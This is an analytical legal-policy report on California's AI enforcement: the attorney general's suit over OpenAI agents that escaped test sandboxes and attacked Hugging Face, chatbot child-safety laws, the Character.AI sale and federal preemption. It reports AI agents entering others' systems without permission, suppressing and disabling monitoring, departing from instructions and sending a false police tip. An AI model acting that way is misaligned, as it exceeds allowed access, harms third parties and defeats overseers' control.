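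Two legislators have criticized SB 53 since the hack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying" with it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time of his comment and had an interest in being proved right, but his claim is plausible because SB 1047 would have regulated safety itself, not only disclosure. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now say that SB 53 should be stronger.

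The 2025 memorandum presents a different difficulty. To show that OpenAI broke its most important promise, Bonta would need evidence of what directors considered when they made safety decisions. He would also need to know what the Safety and Security Committee had heard before he could show that the company had bypassed it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. The promise to keep reducing risks to "teens and others" is easier to apply to the hack, but it is so loose that OpenAI could cite almost any safety work as compliance.

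The memorandum does not protect OpenAI from this lawsuit. Under its terms, neither side gives up its rights in other litigation, and Bonta separately reserved all of his. The memorandum also sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where he has now sued. If evidence in the case shows that directors put investors ahead of safety, he could try to add a claim under the memorandum.

### Counting violations

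Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so every violation that both committed could cost $5,000. The total depends almost entirely on what the judge decides to count:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
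| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user misled about safety, supposing there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first figure treats the number of acknowledged incidents as exactly 80, and the third uses the number of actions that Headwaters Wire reported from the complaint. The figure of one million users is only an illustration.

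Counting agents or their actions seems the least likely approach, because the UCL punishes business practices and the practice here was running the test. Counting incidents is simple, but the penalty for all 80 would be a trivial $400,000. The foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September, about 500,000 times that amount. A single SB 53 violation could cost more than twice as much as the 80 incidents combined.

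The deception claim is the one that could bring large penalties, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. Bonta would have to prove how many Californians OpenAI's safety statements reached, and most ChatGPT users have probably never opened the Preparedness Framework. A statement in a widely seen product announcement would help his case far more than one in a technical document.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. Since 2024, California law has allowed the attorney general to seek such profits in UCL cases. They would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models when the attack happened. The state might argue instead that OpenAI saved money by not monitoring its tests, or that customers bought its products believing the company was more careful than it was.

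Penalties against the foundation would come out of charitable assets, which it is part of Bonta's job to protect. But he still has reasons to sue the foundation. It controls the company, its committee is supposed to oversee safety, and a court order against both would prevent one from blaming the other. He could also ask the judge to make the company pay most of any penalty.

### What a court order could change

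An injunction would probably matter more than the money, unless the judge bases the amount on something close to the number of users. Bonta wants orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance. In principle, a judge could require continuous monitoring of tests, outside checks on sandboxes or prompt reports to the state after an escape. Such requirements would come close to the safety rules that SB 53 leaves out, but they would bind only OpenAI.

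A court order would be difficult to word, because a requirement to use "adequate safeguards" would be too vague to enforce and a list of particular security measures could be out of date within months. The judge might appoint an outside monitor with access to the company's systems. Otherwise, the attorney general's office would have to check compliance itself, which would require the technical staff that Bonta said he was adding in February.

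OpenAI will probably argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already fixed the problem. According to Xinhua, the company says it has built more isolated testing environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. Pusateri also mentioned a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions. California judges generally don't issue injunctions against conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to happen again.

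Bonta has some evidence that it could happen again. According to Boone, he noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and that a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He also said OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, Headwaters Wire reported. Six days is little time to change how a large company tests its models, though the pause may not have been the main remedy.

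### OpenAI's reply and the other labs

Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The facts partly support him. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models entered other organizations' systems without permission. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or simply instruct the models to behave (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

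Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have taken the industry-wide approach that OpenAI's reply implies by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is dated 12 November, four days before Bonta's, and is addressed to the same court. Its examples include a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a university library. One of the groups' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general, whose firm is also helping Virginia and Oregon sue over Grok.

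Private groups face an obstacle that Bonta does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. An advocacy group might claim that it had to spend money responding to the danger, but the companies will certainly contest this. A dismissal of the groups' case on that ground would have little bearing on the strength of Bonta's.

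Claiming unequal treatment would rarely help OpenAI in court. An attorney general can choose which company to sue first, and the Hugging Face attack was arguably the most serious known incident, as Not For Private Gain judged. The statement that every lab has identified the problem could even help Bonta, because it suggests that OpenAI knew what might happen before it ran the tests.

If no developer knows how to contain its most capable models reliably, OpenAI can argue that it did as well as could reasonably be expected. That would be a fairly good defense against the charge that its testing was unfair, but a weak one against the charge that it told the public its safeguards worked.

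OpenAI has 30 days after it receives the complaint to respond in court, so its response is not due before mid-December. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users, but California's suit concerns what happened before any user was involved.

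## How does the office act on chatbots used by children?

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on chatbots that harm children mostly by writing to companies, backing bills and, in November 2026, objecting to the sale of Character.AI's user chats. He is not known to have brought a case under SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which doesn't name him as an enforcer. A stronger law, SB 1119, will let public prosecutors sue, but most of its requirements don't take effect until July 2027.

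Children were among the few subjects Bonta raised when he described the AI program to Reuters in February 2026. He called sexual conversations with young people and advice on suicide unacceptable. By then, his office had been raising both problems with companies for about six months.

### Letters to AI companies

In September 2025 Bonta wrote to OpenAI about its products' inappropriate interactions with children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also met with the company. Reports that a young Californian had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot especially worried them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had just sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking their help and offered to draft a suicide note.

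A few weeks earlier, Bonta had warned 12 of the largest AI companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, of their legal responsibility to children as consumers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes a 2025 coalition of states that also wrote to AI companies, telling them to make sure their chatbots didn't have sexually inappropriate conversations with children.

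The letters' effect is unclear. OpenAI announced parental controls in early September 2025, shortly after the Raine lawsuit but days before Bonta's letter. In its October restructuring agreement, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but the restructuring gave Bonta leverage that he did not have over the other companies.

Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to AI characters, went further in 2025 by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). But families were also suing the company, so the change can't be credited to the attorneys general alone.

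Bonta's January 2026 letter to xAI was about sexual images, including images of minors. It is unclear whether he sent companies any letters in 2026 about children's conversations with chatbots.

### The bills Bonta backed

Bonta's preferred remedy in 2025 was AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as engaging in sexually explicit interactions or encouraging self-harm. Bonta announced his support on 12 September 2025, saying that lawmakers could not wait for companies to put children's well-being ahead of profits.

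Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 a month later. In a passage quoted by Cease and colleagues, he wrote that it was "imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems", and he feared that the bill would in practice ban minors from using chatbots at all. His reading was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a general-purpose chatbot will never say something harmful, so a cautious company might have blocked every user under 18.

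The office supported AB 1064 but sponsored AB 56, which Newsom signed. In California, a bill's sponsor is the official or group that promotes it, while its author is always a legislator. AB 56 requires warning labels on social media for children and teenagers, so it does little about chatbots. In November 2026, Bonta and other attorneys general reaffirmed their support for the US Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026). It is unclear whether Bonta took a position on SB 1119.

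### What SB 243 requires

Newsom signed SB 243 instead of AB 1064, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer service bots, many video game characters and simple voice assistants.

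This definition leaves unclear which general-purpose chatbots the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned that coverage may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether repeated conversations count as a "sustained" relationship.

Operators have three main duties to users of any age. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. They must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

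If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The last rule is narrower than the problem Bonta described to Reuters, because a chatbot could carry on a sexual role-play with a child in text without producing an image or telling the child to do anything. The rules for minors also depend on what the operator knows, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

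A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required regular independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, but the final law does not. From July 2027, operators must instead report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

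### The ballot measure

After the veto, supporters of AB 1064 tried to take the issue to voters. On 22 October 2025 they submitted the California Kids AI Safety Act to Bonta's office, which writes the official title and summary of every proposed ballot measure. Cease and colleagues described the measure as more ambitious than AB 1064, with independent safety audits, a ban on selling children's data and a ban on internet-enabled devices in schools.

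In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group behind the measure, merged their rival proposals. The resulting *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) kept the audits and required the attorney general to enforce the child safety rules and impose penalties.

Neither version is known to have reached the November 2026 ballot. The sponsors probably dropped the campaign in favor of legislation, a possibility Cease and colleagues had identified. If so, they took a risk, because a measure had to qualify by late June and the legislature didn't finish work on SB 1119 until the end of August. But the bill had already passed the Senate 39–0 by the June deadline, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

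### SB 1119 and the safety audits

Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. According to Tobey and colleagues, it is the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess the risks to children and to submit to independent child safety audits.

The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must summarize its test results and explain its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify doing no other tests. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found.

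An independent auditor checks whether the operator has complied with the law. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury and could face criminal charges for knowingly signing a false report.

Operators that allow children must also limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over, stop the chatbot from drawing on past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

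The law lists 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging a child with obscene material. Others are ways that companion chatbots hold users' attention, such as simulating romantic interest, flattering excessively and discouraging a child from taking breaks. The law comes much closer than SB 243 to covering the sexual conversations that Bonta objected to.

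| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Rules for minors apply | When the operator knows the user is a minor | When the operator determines the user is a child, or to everyone |
| Risk assessment | No | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | No | Yes |
| Who the law says may sue | Injured people | Certain public prosecutors, and children harmed by a violation or their parents |

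The change from SB 243's rules for minors to SB 1119's may leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most new California laws do. The replacement rules start six months later. Newsom signed another law amending SB 243 on the same day as SB 1119, and it may close the gap. Otherwise, children will have to rely until July mainly on the self-harm protocol, which protects users of all ages.

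### What the attorney general may enforce

The attorney general can probably enforce SB 243 through the unlawful prong of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) without first identifying an injured child, even though SB 243 itself doesn't give him power to sue. SB 243 supports this route by stating that its remedies are "cumulative" to those in other laws.

No case by the office over children's use of chatbots has come to light as of early December 2026. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is about hacking by its agents. He did sue Meta and TikTok over designs that he says addict young people, so his lawyers have experience with similar arguments. But a violation of SB 243 may be hard to detect from outside the company. An investigator can easily check whether a company has published a self-harm protocol, but needs internal records to learn whether it knew that a particular user was 15.

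SB 1119 gives the attorney general a clearer role because it lets "certain public prosecutors," a term that normally includes him, bring civil actions. A mid-2026 draft set penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, according to the California Legislature, though the final amounts may differ.

The Attorney General can also obtain a company's audit report "for cause", which suggests that he needs a specific reason and can't routinely collect every report. The report stays confidential once he has it. He could try an investigative subpoena instead, which requires much weaker grounds, but a company might argue that the legislature meant "for cause" to be the only way for him to get the report.

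The draft would have required the office to take public complaints about companion chatbots, give researchers access to anonymized audit data and, starting in 2028, publish a yearly report on the audits. GovBuddy's description of the law still mentions the yearly report, but the official digest of the enacted version includes none of these duties. Complaints will go to the companies instead. Without a public report, parents will have little way to compare how different chatbots did in their audits.

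### Objections to the new rules

Age checks affect adults as well as children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Critics of age checks worry that adults will have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot, and that the documents could leak.

SB 1119 reduces this risk by relying first on another law, under which an operating system or app store tells an app the user's age bracket, so the chatbot company may never need to see a document. If that method fails, the company must rely on an age determination made under SB 976, the law on addictive feeds. The age-assurance rules that Bonta must write for social media could therefore also influence how chatbot companies check ages.

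Companies that don't want to check ages can treat every user as a child, but adults would then face the one-hour limit too. A company could lift the limit only for users it actually knew were adults.

Business groups objected to an earlier draft of the bill because some of its duties applied to "users" of any age, although the bill was supposedly about children. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether they meant to regulate chatbots used by adults. The final version mostly refers to a "child user", which addresses much of this complaint.

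The free speech objection is harder to answer. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have free speech rights and the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A chatbot company could argue that banning chatbots from flattering children or claiming to be conscious also restricts what children may read.

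California would reply that it is regulating how a product behaves, and that a chatbot has no opinions to express. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. The same year, a federal appeals court let most of SB 976 take effect, finding that a trade association's challenge would probably fail. The time limits and notification settings in SB 1119 resemble the rules in SB 976, so they are probably the bill's safest parts. Its list of things a chatbot must not say to a child is more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

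Newsom's objection to AB 1064, which he vetoed, applies less to SB 1119, which he signed 11 months later. The new law lets teenagers use companion chatbots and requires companies to take "reasonable measures" instead of being nearly certain that nothing will go wrong. It is therefore easier to comply with but harder to enforce, because a prosecutor will have to show that a company's precautions were unreasonable, not just that they failed.

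### The sale of Character.AI

In 2026, the office took its most forceful known step on children's chatbots in a Delaware bankruptcy court. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and planned to sell its business. Two days later, California and dozens of other states told the court that any sale would have to address the company's safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

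On 23 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general, including Bonta, formally objected to the sale terms. The company was offering the platform with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Many users had confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and some of the chats with children were sexually explicit. The data also included IP addresses and risk scores from the system Character.AI used to flag and protect vulnerable users, and these scores were among the most sensitive data in the sale.

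The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. They also distrusted the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed one day before Character.AI selected its $10 million bid. They asked the court to reject the bidder and the terms, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

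Much of the legal dispute is about what Character.AI promised in its privacy policy. Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy prohibits it. The company argues that its policy allowed this sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states point to the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also cite the federal law that requires a parent's permission before a company shares data about children under 13.

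The coalition made one argument directly related to SB 243, telling the court that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state "companion-chatbot laws" require (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). This is the closest the office is known to have come to enforcing such a law, though an objection to a sale can't produce penalties.

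The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding, but only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. The company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of Character.ai's technology, but the license doesn't cover the app or users' chats.

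The coalition appears to have won its most important point. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) said that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. The company did not credit the attorneys general, but it made the announcement nine days after they objected.

The promise does not cover everything the coalition asked for. Adults' chats will still transfer to the buyer so that users can keep their accounts, and it is unclear whether the buyer must honor requests to delete them. The adult data may include chats from children who gave a false age and from people who have since turned 18, although the coalition had objected to the sale of any chats created by minors. The company also did not explain what will happen to the children's data that it keeps.

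The judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. If he approves it, Smirks and Pangs will have to follow SB 243 for as long as it offers the platform in California, even if the sale contract doesn't mention the law.

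## Can the federal government stop California from enforcing its AI laws?

Congress could stop California from enforcing most of its AI laws, but as of early December 2026 it has not. It dropped two proposals in 2025, and a House draft from June 2026 has not become law. President Trump told his administration in December 2025 to fight state AI laws, but an executive order can't cancel a state law. For now the bigger risk to California is in court, where xAI is challenging on free speech grounds AB 2013, the law on disclosing training data.

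### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption even if the statute doesn't say this, for example if a company can't obey both laws at once or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress has passed no general statute on AI models, so there is little federal law for most of California's AI laws to conflict with.

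In August 2025, however, a federal judge in Sacramento struck down one of California's AI laws, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, an older federal statute that shields websites from liability.

A federal agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not override state rules on how phone companies accounted for their equipment, because Congress had left that subject to the states.

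A president can direct federal agencies and lawyers, but he can't make law for the states on his own. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says that to block a state law under Trump's order, the Commerce Department would need to identify the law, the US Justice Department would need to sue, and a court would need to grant an injunction. Until then, the state law applies. The law firm Weintraub therefore told employers in *Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) to keep following California's rules.

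### Two failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the ban would create "a single national standard for AI" (Hayek, 2025, *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*), but it would have removed state rules without setting a national standard to replace them.

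In May, Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan letter from 40 attorneys general opposing the ban. On 23 June he signed another with privacy regulators from several states, who warned that the ban would undermine existing rights, such as Californians' right to opt out of the sale of their data. They also objected to "conditioning federal funds on compliance with federal policy". By then, senators had rewritten the ban as a condition on broadband money. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The wide margin suggests that Republican opposition mattered more than Bonta's letters.

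Supporters tried again that autumn by seeking to add a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Bonta joined 36 attorneys general in opposing the provision and wrote to Congress separately, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress left the provision out, the second time it had rejected a moratorium, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

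### Trump's executive order

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several jobs:

- The US attorney general must create a task force whose only work is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband money.
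- Other agencies must consider giving grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws.
- The FCC must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws.

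The grant conditions may be the most effective of these, because a state that needed the money could agree not to enforce a law even if no court had overturned it. They are also legally doubtful. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress.

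The Federal Trade Commission's role should matter less to California. AB 2013 and SB 53, the law on the most capable models, require companies to publish information, but neither requires a model to give particular answers.

The order's exemption for child safety laws limits only what White House advisers may propose to Congress. It doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. Some readers thought the order exempted such laws more broadly. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) quoted state senator Josh Becker, who wondered whether California's companion chatbot law was affected, since only part of it is about children.

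Bonta said the day after the signing that the order raised "great concerns", but that "we don't sue until there's action that we can take". His office often sued the Trump administration, so this was probably a judgment about timing. A court might well have dismissed a challenge to an order that had not yet harmed California. He is not known to have sued over it since.

It is unclear how much of the order the administration has carried out. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April that the Commerce Department's list had been due on 11 March, but no list appears to have been published. Without the list, the FCC's deadline for considering a disclosure standard doesn't start to run.

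The US attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 with a one-page memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) had predicted that the order would hit California hardest, because the state had passed more AI regulations than any other. But in April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This was apparently the department's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department is not known to have sued over any of California's AI laws.

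The Colorado case could still matter to California. The US Justice Department argues that Colorado violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups. California's employment law also covers hiring tools with unintended discriminatory effects, so federal lawyers could make much the same argument against it.

### The FCC inquiry

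The FCC had begun its own inquiry in September 2025, before the order. It asked whether state AI laws might be "effectively prohibiting" companies from providing telecommunications services, which a 1996 statute forbids. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied on 18 December that the question was too vague to support a rule. They also argued that AI is an information service, a category the FCC has no authority to regulate.

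The states have the better argument, because publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to prevent anyone from offering phone service. California also won a similar dispute in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the state's net neutrality law. The court held that the FCC could not stop California from regulating broadband because the agency had given up its own authority over broadband by classifying it as an information service. The FCC is not known to have issued any rule preempting state AI laws.

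### The bills of 2026

The most serious proposal so far was a June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 requires no audits, so in that respect the draft was stricter than the law it would have suspended. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft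 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By December, the major federal proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three, including a revised one from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. Such a law would set a minimum and let states go further, so SB 53 could stay in force. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump would have to sign it, and he might insist on preemption in return.

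No known letter from Bonta addresses the 2026 bills. His clearest statement that year was to Reuters in February, when he warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it had already deadlocked on data protection and AI.

### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a national rule is that, without one, the strictest large state can set terms for the whole country, because a developer usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere. People in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators. The dangers that SB 53 deals with, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack, also cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence and security agencies that California lacks.

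Trump's order adds that 50 sets of rules are a burden, especially for startups. The effect on startups depends on the law. Most of SB 53 applies only to large companies, but AB 2013 and SB 942, the law on labeling AI-generated media, also cover startups. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has lobbied against state AI rules, welcomed the order because it let companies build "while Congress finishes the job".

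Bonta argues that Congress rarely finishes such legislation. California passed its main privacy law in 2018, and Congress still had not passed a general one when he spoke to Reuters more than seven years later. He also argues that states receive consumers' complaints first and can respond faster. The privacy regulators who signed the June 2025 letter pointed out that technology companies had grown while following state privacy laws.

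The argument about complaints is convincing for chatbots and deepfakes, where the victims are members of the public, but weaker for what happens inside an AI lab. Hugging Face itself found the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and no consumer could have reported it. Speed also has a drawback, since quick changes like the rewrite of SB 942 give companies a reason to complain about unstable rules.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

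Companies can attack a state law in court without any help from Congress. xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three claims:

- **Property.** The state would be taking trade secrets without paying for them, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
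- **Speech.** The state would be forcing the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

The speech claim has received the most attention, and its outcome depends heavily on which test the court uses. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that the law serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. Courts apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some purely factual disclosures about products.

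Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his order at length. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models, and he therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He also found the property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

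The California Department of Justice "celebrates this key win", a spokesperson said, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But the judge wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning on free speech grounds, and that evidence might show the summaries to be of little use to consumers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argues that the only interest California put forward in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify forcing a company to speak, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In a later brief it said that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level facts and that xAI has not named a specific trade secret it would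 have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state and asks the court for a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judges heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. xAI's fears about trade secrets therefore look exaggerated, unless the state later says the summary is too general. Bonta is not known to have enforced the law against anyone.

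### How other free speech challenges have gone

California has lost two similar cases, so it can't count on winning this one. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a state law that made social media platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, found that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment, and sent the case back to the lower court. California later agreed not to enforce the rules.

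Christopher Kohls, who makes altered videos of politicians, challenged a law against deceptive election deepfakes. In October 2024 he won a preliminary injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the judge struck the law down in August 2025.

AB 2013 is easier to defend than either law. It doesn't restrict what anyone may publish, and listing data sources is more factual than defining hate speech. SB 53 is harder to judge. It makes developers publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly opinions, but the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is much stronger than its interest in informing shoppers. No known lawsuit challenges SB 53.

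A narrow win for xAI would change little, because the company is challenging AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI, and the appeal is about temporary relief. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling could also threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53.

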